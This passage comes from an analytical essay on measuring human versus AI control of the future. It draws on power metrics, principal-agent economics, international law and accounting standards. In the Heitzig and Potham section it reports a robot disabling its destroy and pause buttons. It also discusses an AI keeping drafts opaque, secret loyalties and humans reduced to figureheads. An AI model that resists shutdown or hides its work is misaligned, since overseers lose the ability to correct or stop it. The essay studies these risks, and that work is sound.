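The long-term score is the expected sum of these scores over all future moments, with later ones discounted. A higher ξ gives more weight to those with the least power, and setting η above 1 discourages trading power at one time for power at another. With ξ = 1, reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 always lowers the score if only one other person gains and that person already had at least 1 bit. The ruler's enormous power in the loyal-agents case therefore couldn't compensate for everyone else losing their last choice.

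Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid world with one robot and one human behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way. Their analysis of other situations suggests that such a robot would limit the number of options it offers people, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. The best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how rationally the person chooses. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19.

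The same analysis has the more worrying result that the robot will usually disable a button that would destroy it, because a destroyed robot can't go on helping. If it judges itself helpful enough, it may disable its pause button too. Much as in the steward case, people could then have a great deal of power by this measure while the robot decided whether they could ever stop it.

### What each measure assumes

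| Measure | How others behave | Time horizon | Which outcomes count as different |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensuring and preventing | In any way open to them | None built in, since an option can be a plan for all time | Whatever the list of outcomes separates |
| Dahl's difference | As they are likely to | Any date we choose | One outcome against all the rest |
| Empowerment | In a fixed pattern | A set number of steps | States that the sensor can tell apart |
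| Turner's POWER | In a fixed pattern, as part of the environment | The whole future, discounted | States with different rewards |
| Heitzig and Potham's metric | According to a model of people's habits, beliefs and mistakes | The whole future, discounted | The goals that people might have |

Most of the disagreement in the example comes from different assumptions about other people. The AI systems control nothing if the humans might do anything, but they have nearly a full bit of empowerment if the humans usually approve. Since control has to be reliable, I would want to know what the AI systems could achieve if the humans began to resist, and the humans' past behaviour may be a poor guide to that.

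Discounting is a serious problem when measuring influence over the long-run future. Heitzig and Potham use a discount factor of 0.99 per step in their experiment. If each step were a year, an outcome a thousand years away would count for about 0.00004 of its full value. An agent could determine everything that happens after the next few centuries and barely change its score. Turner and co-authors show that their measure still works without discounting. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead set a finite window and give its last step the same weight as its first. They also allow goals that concern a whole history, such as never entering a certain room. Human survival is such a goal, since no single moment before the end of the window can guarantee it.

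The list of outcomes matters just as much in the divided-holdings case. The AI systems have nearly all the power if we list a separate goal for every star that someone might settle, but the humans have nearly all of it if we list the ways in which people on Earth might live.

The choice of measure matters even in artificial settings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a person with enough power to reach many different goals can't have very low empowerment, but that high empowerment doesn't guarantee success at any goal. In their simulations of random one-step environments, power, goal revelation and empowerment were correlated but ranked the same state highest only about half the time.

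### Tracking disempowerment

Influence is much harder to measure in a real society than in the example, where there are three outcomes and we know every probability. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, said that the chief executive of the forecasting platform Metaculus and some others were trying to create a Gradual Disempowerment Index to track how much agency people are losing. He had no figures from it to report.

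He explained that progress was difficult because the index needs a definition of what it means for a group to want something, and an account of what would have happened if the group had wanted something else. Heitzig and Potham's formula needs the same information, and we could apply it to the example only by making up the numbers.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and nation-states, so an index might track human influence over each. But the available statistics are easy to misread. Duvenaud, for example, doubts that the share of people in work is the right thing to ask about. People might lose their jobs but still control the government, or stay employed and have no say in anything.

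Partly for this reason, he and some colleagues were trying to train language models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1930. They could then test how well a forecasting method predicts 1940 headlines, and apply the same method to a model trained on text up to 2025. This might show where institutions are heading before anyone has agreed on an index, although it would forecast events rather than measure influence.

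Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a narrower method, which monitors the power of people who use a particular AI system. It uses the system's interaction logs to compare how often users achieve their goals with how often they would have done so by chance. A large gap indicates that users have the power to get what they want.

This looks much more practical than an index for all of humanity, if we can tell from the logs what users were trying to do. But it covers only what happens within each interaction. In the race case, every owner might get exactly what they asked of their AI system, thousands of times a day, and the race could still lead to a world that none of them wanted.

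## Holding office and holding power: de jure and de facto control

De jure control is control that someone has by law, office or ownership. De facto control is control that someone can actually exercise, regardless of the rules. The same person usually has both, because most people obey whoever holds legal office. But an officeholder who depends on someone else for information, money or force may have de jure control without de facto control.

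The last Merovingian kings of the Franks ruled in name only. By the early eighth century their chief official, the mayor of the palace, commanded the army and ran the government. Charlemagne's biographer Einhard wrote that the king sat on his throne, received ambassadors, and gave them answers that others had taught him or even ordered him to give. Einhard served the family that overthrew these kings, so he may well have exaggerated. In 751 the mayor, Pippin, sent the last of them to a monastery and took the crown with the pope's support. Someone who judged control by titles would date the change to 751, decades after the mayors had gained it.

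### Deciding without knowing the options

Officeholders can also lose control because they don't know enough. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) studies this with an economic model. It calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". These terms correspond closely to de jure and de facto control.

In the model, a principal, such as a board of directors, hires an agent, such as a manager, to find a project. At least three projects are possible, and they look the same until someone investigates. The principal's favourite would earn her a profit of B. The agent's favourite would give him a private benefit, such as better career prospects. They can also do nothing, which gives both zero. For both the principal and the agent, at least one project is so bad that they would rather do nothing than pick blindly.

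The principal has probability E of learning the payoffs of every project, and the agent has probability e. Otherwise they learn nothing. Each can raise their own probability by working harder. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because on average it is better for her than doing nothing. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e.

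| | Principal's choice | Agent's choice | No project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E = 0.6, e = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| E = 0.05, e = 0.99 | 0.05 | about 0.94 | about 0.01 |

The principal has the same legal rights in both rows and could reject any proposal, but in the second row she almost never has a reason to.

How well she does depends on how far the agent's interests agree with hers. Aghion and Tirole measure this with a number α, between 0 and 1, such that the agent's favourite project earns her αB on average. Leaving out the cost of her own effort, she can expect:

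$$E B + (1 - E)\, e\, \alpha B$$

With E = 0.05 and e = 0.99, this is about 0.90B if α is 0.9, but only about 0.14B if α is 0.1. With E = 0.6 and e = 0.5, it is 0.78B or 0.62B. A principal with a like-minded and very capable agent can thus do better with almost no real authority than with a lot of it. But in the first case the agent makes about 94 per cent of the decisions, regardless of how well his choices suit her.

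Agreement also affects how hard she works. A small increase in E is worth (1 − αe)B to her per unit. If e is 0.99, that is about 0.90B when α is 0.1, but only 0.11B when α is 0.9. She has the least reason to check an agent who is capable and usually shares her aims. In the figurehead case, officials might have stopped reading the drafts for this reason, without anyone deceiving them. The model covers a single decision, so it leaves out what might happen if the officials' judgment weakened from disuse and the drafts then got worse.

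Overload and urgency have similar effects. A principal with many subordinates can give each less attention, and one who has to decide quickly checks the work only briefly. AI systems that drafted thousands of documents a day would cause both problems.

The agent may also not want to help the principal investigate. Suppose he has information that would make investigating easier. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate gains from sharing it only if β is greater than e, where β is the share of his own best payoff that he expects from the principal's favourite project. If e is 0.99, their interests would have to match almost perfectly for him to gain. An AI system that nearly always knew the options, and cared which one the officials chose, would therefore have a reason to keep its drafts hard to read.

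### How power can survive new rules

Even people who know exactly what they want may not get it when the law gives them the right to decide. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson, in *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence* (2006), explain this by distinguishing the power that political institutions allocate from the power that groups get through organisation, lobbying, bribery or force. They call only the second kind "de facto political power". De facto control as defined here corresponds instead to a group's overall power, which combines both kinds, because the group with more overall power decides.

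Their main example is the American South after the Civil War. Slavery ended and freed slaves gained the vote, but the old landowning elite kept its wealth, education and ability to organise, and it blocked the distribution of land to freed slaves. After the last Northern troops left in 1877, literacy tests and poll taxes soon took the vote away from them. The economy continued to depend on badly paid, poorly educated workers, and in the 1940s the region's income per person was still only about half the national level.

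In the simplest version of their model, landowners want labour institutions that keep wages low, which would earn each of them R. Landowner i spends θᵢ on political influence. The elite's power is φΣθᵢ, where φ measures how much power each unit of spending buys. The workers are too numerous to organise reliably, so their power is a random amount ω, plus a fixed bonus η if the country is a democracy. Each landowner chooses θᵢ to maximise:

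$$F\Big(\varphi \sum_j \theta_j - \eta\Big) R - \theta_i$$

F is the probability that the elite wins, and η drops out of the formula if there is no democracy. Landowners keep spending until one more unit would add only one unit to what they expect to gain. That point depends on the elite's spending power minus the workers' bonus, so as long as the elite spends something under both systems:

$$\varphi \sum_j \theta_j^{\text{democracy}} - \eta = \varphi \sum_j \theta_j^{\text{no democracy}}$$

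For example, suppose φ is 2 and the landowners spend 20 without democracy, which gives them 40 units of power. Democracy then gives the workers a bonus of 10 units. The landowners raise their spending to 25, which gives them 50 units, or 40 after subtracting the workers' bonus. The workers can now vote, but they are just as likely as before to end up with low wages.

Acemoglu and Robinson point out that this exact offset is a special result. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), they find that the offset may be only partial in a model with many periods. They also find that a moderate democratic advantage can make the elite more dominant, because the elite then has more to fear from the future and so more reason to invest now. If democratic institutions are strong enough, however, democracy can become permanent. In the South, the old order broke down after machines began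 to pick cotton, many black workers moved north, and the civil rights movement and the federal government intervened. In the model's terms, these changes reduced what the landowners could gain from low wages and how much power their efforts could bring them.

Suppose the public in the figurehead case grew worried and passed a law giving officials more time and wider powers to reject drafts. If the AI systems, or the companies that own them, had a shared stake in the outcome and could organise to protect it, they might cancel the law's effect by lobbying harder or producing more persuasive briefings. This is Acemoglu and Robinson's mechanism, and breaking up the powerful group would help to counter it. Thousands of separate drafters with no common interest would not organise such resistance, but the law could still fail for Aghion and Tirole's reason if officials understood the drafts no better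 than before. Fixing that would require officials who can judge what they sign.

### When a veto is only a formality

A veto gives someone real power over a proposal if they can understand the proposal, bear the consequences of rejecting it, and replace whoever made it. Without these abilities, the veto may be only a formal power.

Someone can understand a proposal without following every clause. Aghion and Tirole describe a principal who knows that one of the projects would lose her money but can't tell which. If she can verify the agent's evidence, she can refuse to approve anything until he shows that his proposal isn't that one. Officials might likewise demand proof that a budget won't cause a famine, even if they can't follow the budget. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, describes an economics paper with the broader claim that people's ability to control a mostly automated economy will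 depend on monitoring and verifying what machines do. But if only another AI system can check the proof officials demand, they have to know whether to trust that system.

The harm that refusal would cause matters even to someone who understands a proposal perfectly. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, a principal who refuses a project loses only its benefits. They also consider decisions that a principal can reverse only at great loss to herself, as when a legislature impeaches a president or shareholders fight to remove a board. She then intervenes only if the agent's choice would harm her more than reversing it would. If refusing a budget would do 50 units of damage and a bad budget would do 30, officials would knowingly sign the bad budget. Refusal also gets harder when several superiors must agree on it.

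Officials who can't replace the proposer can only accept the latest draft or keep the status quo. Repeatedly sending drafts back might get them better ones, but only if the proposer wants their approval enough to make the changes. To control the outcome, officials need someone who will write the draft they want. A different AI system might do this, unless it is so similar to the old one that it produces much the same draft.

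The number of refusals is poor evidence of who holds real control. As Aghion and Tirole note, agents who expect a project to be turned down may never propose it, so a strong veto might go unused for years. A superior may also let small matters pass on purpose, to encourage initiative, while still stepping in on important ones, which Aghion and Tirole distinguish from rubber-stamping. It would be more informative to plant a serious flaw in a draft and see whether officials found it, or to have them reject a real draft and see what happened next. Rules that require human oversight of AI face the same difficulty, since a signature alone is very weak evidence of real oversight.

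The officials in the figurehead case can't judge the drafts, so they have de jure control over where civilisation goes but not de facto control. If they can bear the consequences of refusing a draft, they can still decide whether a particular change goes ahead, which gives them influence. The case belongs in the AI branch if the AI systems resemble Aghion and Tirole's agent, who has a favourite project and gets it, and in the nobody branch if the AI systems share no aim.

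### Would ownership keep humans in control?

Even if humans did no useful work in an AI economy, they might still own it. Retired people already live off savings, pensions and investments, and younger people don't rob them, although they easily could.

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so it matters most that the locals obey the law and respect property. Hanson thinks humans could prosper for a long time in whatever strange world the robots create, if the robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he explains that societies don't rob their retirees because the robbery would be expensive to organise, retirees have ties throughout society, and everyone else would worry about being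 next.

Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, illustrates the argument with Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion, not counting federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, or easily win a war against them. He thinks the main reason they don't is that it would destroy trust in property everywhere and wreck the economy. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason to leave humans alone, even if humans lived entirely off what they owned.

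Assadi also explains when this would fail. A single system that overtook everyone else would not need the existing economy. A group of systems might coordinate so well that they no longer needed property rules to keep the peace among themselves. Or AI systems might adopt a new rule that only AI systems can own things. He estimates a 5–10 per cent chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself and one system could pull far ahead.

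Others doubt that legal rights would protect people for long. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) accepts that humanity might live well as a class of investors, but denies that this would happen by default in a competitive AI economy. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces human labour will weaken society's incentives to care about humans. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit complains that economists often assume, without saying so, that the basic structure of society will survive such a change. For example, *Capital in the 22nd Century* proposes a global, highly progressive tax on capital as essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme, but the tax would work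 only if someone were able to collect it.

A property right is a form of de jure control, which humans currently enforce as judges, police and soldiers. They can also strike or revolt if a government ignores them. In an automated economy, humans might do none of this work, and a strike would then have little effect. Freed slaves in the American South also had legal rights, but those rights proved weak after federal troops withdrew.

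The comparison with retirees also overlooks that workers have a personal interest in how society treats the old because they expect to grow old themselves, while AI systems don't expect to become human. And taking one group's property doesn't always bring down the whole system. Slave societies enforced property law among free people for generations while denying it to slaves. AI systems might similarly think a rule that excludes only humans is clear enough not to threaten them.

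None of this refutes Hanson and Assadi, because AI systems that need the law for their own dealings could enforce it. Assadi argues that secure property doesn't depend on affection or on the balance of hard power. From his reading of history, he thinks expropriation is more likely if a separate and extremely powerful society of AI systems suddenly confronts humanity than if AI systems join human organisations gradually. But he also discusses Andrew Jackson's removal of the Cherokees from land that treaties had guaranteed them. Assadi considers this a mistake that harmed the United States, partly because other tribes then had less reason to trust its promises. The government did it anyway, so the long-run harm from breaking the rules doesn't always deter the people who could break them.

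Even if property rights hold, they may protect humans' comfort but not their control. Hanson expects retired humanity to have "a comfortable if not central place" from which to watch events. Owners could have more than that if their shares let them direct AI companies, but the same questions apply to them as to the officials. If they can't judge what their companies are doing, can't afford to stop them, and can replace one AI manager only with another much like it, they are figureheads who receive dividends. A world could therefore belong in the AI branch even if its humans were rich, safe and legally in charge of everything.

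## Control through proxies: people who act through AI agents

Owners who can't run a company can hire someone who can. Most large undertakings work this way, with a principal who decides what she wants and a proxy (a person, an organisation or an AI system) who does the work. In the loyal-agents case, the ruler is the principal and the AI systems are her proxies, so to classify that world we need to know when a proxy's acts count as control by the principal.

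### Why proxies go astray

Economists call the proxy an "agent" and the person he acts for the "principal". A principal-agent problem arises when he may not act as she would wish. With human proxies, the problem comes from a mix of different aims and unequal information. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, explains that different aims alone don't cause it. In the idealised economic model, a principal who knew as much as her proxy could write a contract that gave him enough reason to serve her. In practice, she can't see everything he does, may not know how able he is when she hires him, and may be unable to prove his failures in court. The problem can also arise when they share the same aims, because a well-meaning proxy may do something she doesn't want if one of them lacks information the other has.

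LaCroix describes three axes along which an AI system can be misaligned. On the objectives axis, the system's formal goal doesn't match what its principal wants. On the information axis, the principal can't observe or verify what the system does. The principals axis concerns whose interests count, because developers, users, regulators and the people a system affects often want different things. A system can do well on one axis and badly on another, but failures on different axes also reinforce each other. For example, predictive policing systems that learn from biased arrest records have a faulty objective, and the communities they affect most have the least opportunity to correct it.

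If we count only the ruler as a principal, the AI systems in the loyal-agents case do very well on the first two axes, because their goals match hers and she can check their work. They are badly misaligned if we count everyone else as well. LaCroix concludes that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve this. But the person a proxy serves isn't always in control. For example, a baby has no control over an inheritance that a trustee manages faultlessly on the baby's behalf.

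### Militias and the states behind them

International courts have had to decide when a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group it supports. In the 1980s the United States backed the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. According to press reports, the force grew from about 500 men in December 1981 to 12,000 in November 1983, as American money and equipment arrived. A former rebel leader testified that the CIA told his group in 1983 not to destroy farms and crops, then told it the opposite in 1984.

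Nicaragua asked the International Court of Justice to hold the United States responsible for killings and kidnappings by the contras. In 1986, the court declined, holding that even a "preponderant or decisive" American part in funding, training, choosing targets and planning was not enough. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the crimes took place.

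The court also distinguished between control the United States could have had and control it used. For some years the contras depended so heavily on American aid that a threat to withdraw it gave the United States a "potential for control". But the court lacked evidence that the United States had used this potential to direct the contras' strategy and tactics. Our working definition treats control as an ability, so unused control would count, provided the threat would have worked. The evidence that it would have worked is mixed. Congress stopped authorising military aid from October 1984 and the contras fought on, though by then they also had private American donors.

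In 1999 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) adopted a looser test in an appeal in the case of Duško Tadić, whom prosecutors had charged with crimes in Bosnia in 1992. Some of the charges applied only if the war was international. After the Yugoslav army formally withdrew on 19 May 1992, that depended on whether the Bosnian Serb army was acting on behalf of Yugoslavia. The trial judges used the effective control test and did not find that it was. The appeal judges accepted the trial judges' findings of fact but rejected their test, holding that a state needs only overall control of an organised armed group. A state has overall control if it finances or equips the group and also helps to coordinate or plan its general military activity, even if it doesn't order particular acts. By this test, the appeal judges found that Yugoslavia did control the Bosnian Serb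 army in 1992.

The appeal judges kept a stricter test for individuals and disorganised crowds, whose acts count as a state's only if the state gave specific instructions or publicly approved the act afterwards. The students who stormed the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, for example, did not at first act for Iran, but became its agents once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities endorsed the occupation. The judges treated organised groups differently because their members normally obey the group's head, so whoever controls the leadership can expect to control the rest. The same reasoning might apply to AI systems. Thousands of systems under one chain of command resemble an army, while thousands built by different companies for different purposes may be more like a crowd.

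Overall control leaves a proxy a lot of freedom. The IRMCT, the tribunal that took over the ICTY's remaining work, includes a 2001 judgment in its digest of rulings, *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*. The judges held that a state can have overall control of an armed force that chooses its own means and tactics, as long as the two share a strategy.

The ICJ later returned to its stricter test. Bosnian Serb forces committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995, and Bosnia argued that Yugoslavia was responsible. The ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) explains that Bosnia had to show that Yugoslavia had effective control of each operation. The court found that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided on the killings without instructions from Belgrade. Cassese (2007), in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ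 Judgment*, notes that the court refused to apply the overall control test, which he had helped to write as an appeal judge in Tadić. The court thought that a test for whether a war is international need not also settle whether a state is responsible for a massacre, although the Tadić appeal judges had insisted that logically the conditions must be the same. A dissenting judge argued, in an opinion published with the judgment (ICJ, 2007), that overall control is the better test when a state and an armed group share a criminal purpose.

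The choice of test may not fully explain the different result, because the Srebrenica case concerned events three years later, when Yugoslavia's links with the Bosnian Serbs were somewhat weaker. The court still held that Yugoslavia had broken its duty to prevent genocide. Yugoslavia had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other state that had signed the Genocide Convention, and it did nothing. The court could find a breach based on influence alone because Bosnia didn't have to prove that Yugoslavia could definitely have stopped the massacre.

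Responsibility can extend even further than influence over a particular act. The ICTY's appeal judges cite a 1926 ruling about Mexican soldiers who joined a mob that killed several Americans, although a local official had ordered the soldiers to protect them. Mexico still had to answer for the soldiers' acts, because otherwise a government could escape responsibility whenever its soldiers disobeyed. This is a sensible rule for deciding who should pay compensation, but a government whose soldiers do the opposite of what it orders has lost control of them, at least for the moment.

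Neither test quite fits the long-run future. The effective control test is too fine-grained, since a ruler could decide where civilisation goes without directing every patrol that keeps order. The overall control test is closer to the right scale, but a state can meet it by taking part in planning. That might be only influence, because someone who attends every planning meeting may never be able to change the plan.

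### Managers and owners

Accountants face a similar problem when one company has a stake in another. The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (IFRS 10) requires a parent company to present combined accounts for itself and every company it controls. To control another company, an investor must have power over it, have exposure or rights to returns that vary with the company's performance, and be able to use its power to affect those returns (Better Regulation, 2020).

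The last two conditions exclude many people who make important decisions. A manager who chooses all of a fund's investments for a modest fixed fee has power over the fund but uses it on behalf of the investors. IFRS Library's *IFRS 10* (2025) summarises the rule that an agent exercising delegated decision-making rights does not have control. To tell an agent from a principal, accountants consider how much freedom the manager has, how the fund pays him, what other stakes he holds and who can remove him. If a single party can dismiss him without giving a reason, he is an agent, regardless of the other factors. If several parties would have to agree, the right to dismiss him carries less weight.

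The holder must also be able to use the right in practice. The accounting standard *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* lists obstacles that could prevent this, including a lack of the information needed to use the right and a lack of other managers able to do the work. Owners who can't judge their AI managers, and can replace them only with similar ones, would face both obstacles.

Unlike the ICJ in the Nicaragua case, accountants count power that an investor has never used, as long as the investor can use it now. This is close to our working definition. The condition about returns is also useful if we extend "returns" to anything that bears on an agent's goals. Suppose an AI system makes every investment decision in the world but has no goals that any result could serve or frustrate. It would have power but no returns, much like the thermostat that doesn't set its own target. If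 no one else could direct or remove the AI system, no one would be in control.

### Supervision and the responsibility gap

We usually hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour because they know how it works and can control it. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn from experience undermine this reasoning, because they may do things that neither their makers nor their operators could have foreseen. He concluded that in such cases it would be unjust to blame either of them, and that nobody else is left to blame.

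Nyholm argued in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) that people had been too quick to find responsibility gaps. He accepted that self-driving cars and military robots act in a limited sense, since they pursue goals and adjust to their surroundings. But they do so in collaboration with people, who choose the goals, supervise the work and can stop or modify the machine. He therefore held the people responsible, even if they don't know exactly how the machine works. For Nyholm, the hard question is often which people are responsible, because a car's owner may know much less about its performance than the company that monitors and updates it.

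International criminal law includes a similar idea. Case Matrix Network, a collection of legal materials on international crimes, quotes a 2014 ruling that a commander has "effective control" of subordinates if he has the material ability to prevent or punish their crimes. The same phrase appears in the Nicaragua case, but under this ruling the commander needn't have directed the operation.

Being able to stop a machine does little good if its supervisor notices a problem too late or not at all. Nyholm's argument is therefore strongest for machines whose results are easy to judge and whose mistakes are easy to correct. Matthias's objection is stronger for decisions whose effects take decades to appear, including many that would shape the long-run future. But even where he is right that no person is responsible, it doesn't follow that the machine is in control, because its surprising behaviour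 may not serve any aim of its own.

### One ruler and many machines

Rulers have always needed other people to collect taxes and guard prisons, and those people can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would need fewer people to cooperate, and a small group or even one person might be able to seize power. The danger could come from heads of state or from people who run AI companies. They also warn of AI systems with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve an institution while really serving someone else. Anyone relying on the official chain of command would then misidentify the system's principal.

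The argument is about what more capable systems might make possible. No one has yet taken over a country in this way. If someone did, and extended their rule to the whole world, that would be the loyal-agents case.

At first the ruler gives clear orders, can judge the results and can dismiss any system. She controls this world under IFRS 10's conditions, and she is the responsible party on Nyholm's account. She also has overall control. She controls less under the effective control test, because one person can direct only a tiny fraction of what her systems do each day. But the ICJ also treats a group as part of the state if the group depends on the state completely and is merely its instrument. Perfectly obedient systems might well meet that condition, and then everything they did would count as hers.

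By our working definition, the ruler controls a question if her systems would bring about whichever answer she chose. For example, they settle other planets or stay on Earth, whichever she tells them to do. This world belongs in the human branch, even though billions of people have no say in it.

Now suppose she understands less each year, then gives only vague orders, and finally can no longer dismiss the systems.

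| Test | She understands less | Her orders become vague | She can't dismiss the systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective control | She controls the operations she orders | She loses control | She has already lost it |
| Overall control | She keeps it while she helps to plan | She keeps it while she shares in the strategy | She keeps it while she shares in the strategy |
| IFRS 10 | She keeps it while she knows enough to use her right of dismissal | She keeps it | She loses it |
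| Nyholm's supervision | She keeps it while she can judge results | She keeps it | She loses it if she can't stop the systems either |
| Working definition | She loses questions whose answers she can't judge | She loses questions that the systems settle by their own preferences | She loses it unless their obedience is secure |

**Understanding.** The ruler can still control what her systems achieve after she stops understanding how they work. If she orders cheap electricity, she can see whether the lights stay on and what the power costs. But she will find it much harder to judge whether the next generation of AI systems will share her aims, and on questions like that she may end up like the officials who sign whatever they are given.

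If a state or company uses AI to dominate the world, O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues expect its leaders to rely on the AI more and more, willingly or because it manipulates them, until they are "mere figureheads". Their preliminary map of ways AI could become uncontrollable calls this "takeover from within", which ends when the humans are no longer needed. But a ruler can be unnecessary to the work and still be in control. A system that could predict all her orders might simply carry them out sooner. She loses control only if the system would ignore her when she wanted something it hadn't predicted, or if it could shape her wishes to suit itself.

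Suppose the ruler gives her AI systems only a vague order to bring about peace and prosperity. They could do this with open or closed borders, and they choose closed ones. This policy isn't hers under the effective control test, because she never directed it, but it could be under the overall control test, since the systems may have chosen only how to carry out a strategy they share with her.

Under our working definition, who controls the question also depends on what the systems would have done if she had preferred open borders. If they would have worked out her preference, or asked her, and then opened the borders, she controls the question even though she gave no order about it. If they would have closed the borders anyway because they preferred to, the systems control it. If she has no view on borders, the systems settle the matter for now, but she can take it back by forming one. A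 vague order therefore gives away less control than it seems to if the proxy is loyal, and possibly a great deal if it isn't.

Under IFRS 10, losing the right to dismiss the AI systems matters most, because the systems then have power that no one can take away. If they also have goals that their decisions serve, they meet all three conditions and the world moves to the AI branch. If they have no such goals, it moves to the nobody branch. Strangely, under the overall control test, a ruler who still helps to plan would keep overall control of systems that she could neither stop nor replace.

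By our working definition, the ruler can hold control without the right of dismissal if her systems would reliably obey her anyway. Human rulers need the threat of dismissal because their soldiers and officials have ambitions of their own. AI systems might obey because their makers built them to, and if nothing could change that, the ruler could still have whichever future she chose. (If they went on obeying her orders after her death, no living person would be choosing.) But if the systems obey only because they are currently willing to, she is in much the same position as the people in the steward case, who get what they want for as long as a more powerful agent agrees to provide it.

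The ruler may be unable to tell which of these situations she is in. Her orders might succeed for decades just because none of them conflicts with the systems' goals. She would find out only by giving an order that did, and by then the systems might have been in control for years.

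## Meaningful human control as a test

Military commanders may face a smaller version of the ruler's problem. Some weapons can select and attack targets on their own, and diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing how much control people must keep over them. Their phrase, "meaningful human control", is now also used for self-driving cars, surgery and hiring. Philosophers have turned it into a test for individual systems, and we can try the same test on a whole civilisation.

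### The weapons negotiations

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for legal limits on weapons, called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in 2012. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that international law should require meaningful human control over individual attacks. Later that year, its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) urged diplomats to work out what such control consists of and when it stops being meaningful. The CCW is a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. In a briefing for British members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control has to be more than pressing a button when prompted by a computer.

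Other people soon dropped the words "over individual attacks". The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warned in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that the shortened phrase could refer to control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. Control at one level doesn't guarantee control at another, since a commander might control every attack and have no say in where the war is heading.

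A group of government experts has since drafted elements of a possible agreement, replacing "meaningful" with "context-appropriate". According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2024 draft would have banned the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The July 2026 draft still required human judgement and control and listed practical measures for achieving them, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). That draft would also have banned the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. The ICRC welcomed these provisions but objected that the draft didn't ban autonomous weapons that target people directly.

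States interpret the wording on control differently. A United Nations transcript records Türkiye's view that the experts' final report sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct human control of a weapon.

The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026. States gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They did not commit to binding rules, although 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly a month earlier. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* points out. Activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States for the weaker result. In March, ThePrint had reported that both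 countries opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to work out what the phrase meant while diplomats argued over it. They start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that a person is responsible for an ordinary action only if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see that a stranger in the street needs help and still be unable to go out, because their decisions don't respond to that reason. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons well enough, but through a process that someone else instilled.

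Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process by which people act, however many layers of software lie in between. They adapt Fischer and Ravizza's theory into two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The first condition, **tracking**, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A system that does the right thing on one occasion meets this condition only if it would have acted differently had the reasons or the facts been different.

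This idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you are watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final, and you leave to make coffee. While you are away, rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows last year's final between the same players. You come back, see Federer win, and switch off, believing he is the champion. Federer later wins the real match too, so your belief is true. But you don't know it, because you would have believed it even if he had lost.

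Machines can also be right by accident. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the program had learned to identify wolves by the snow. It gave the right answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow, which it labeled a wolf.

The second condition is **tracing**. At least one person who helps design or use the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. This understanding can come well before the action. A drunk driver, for example, is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving.

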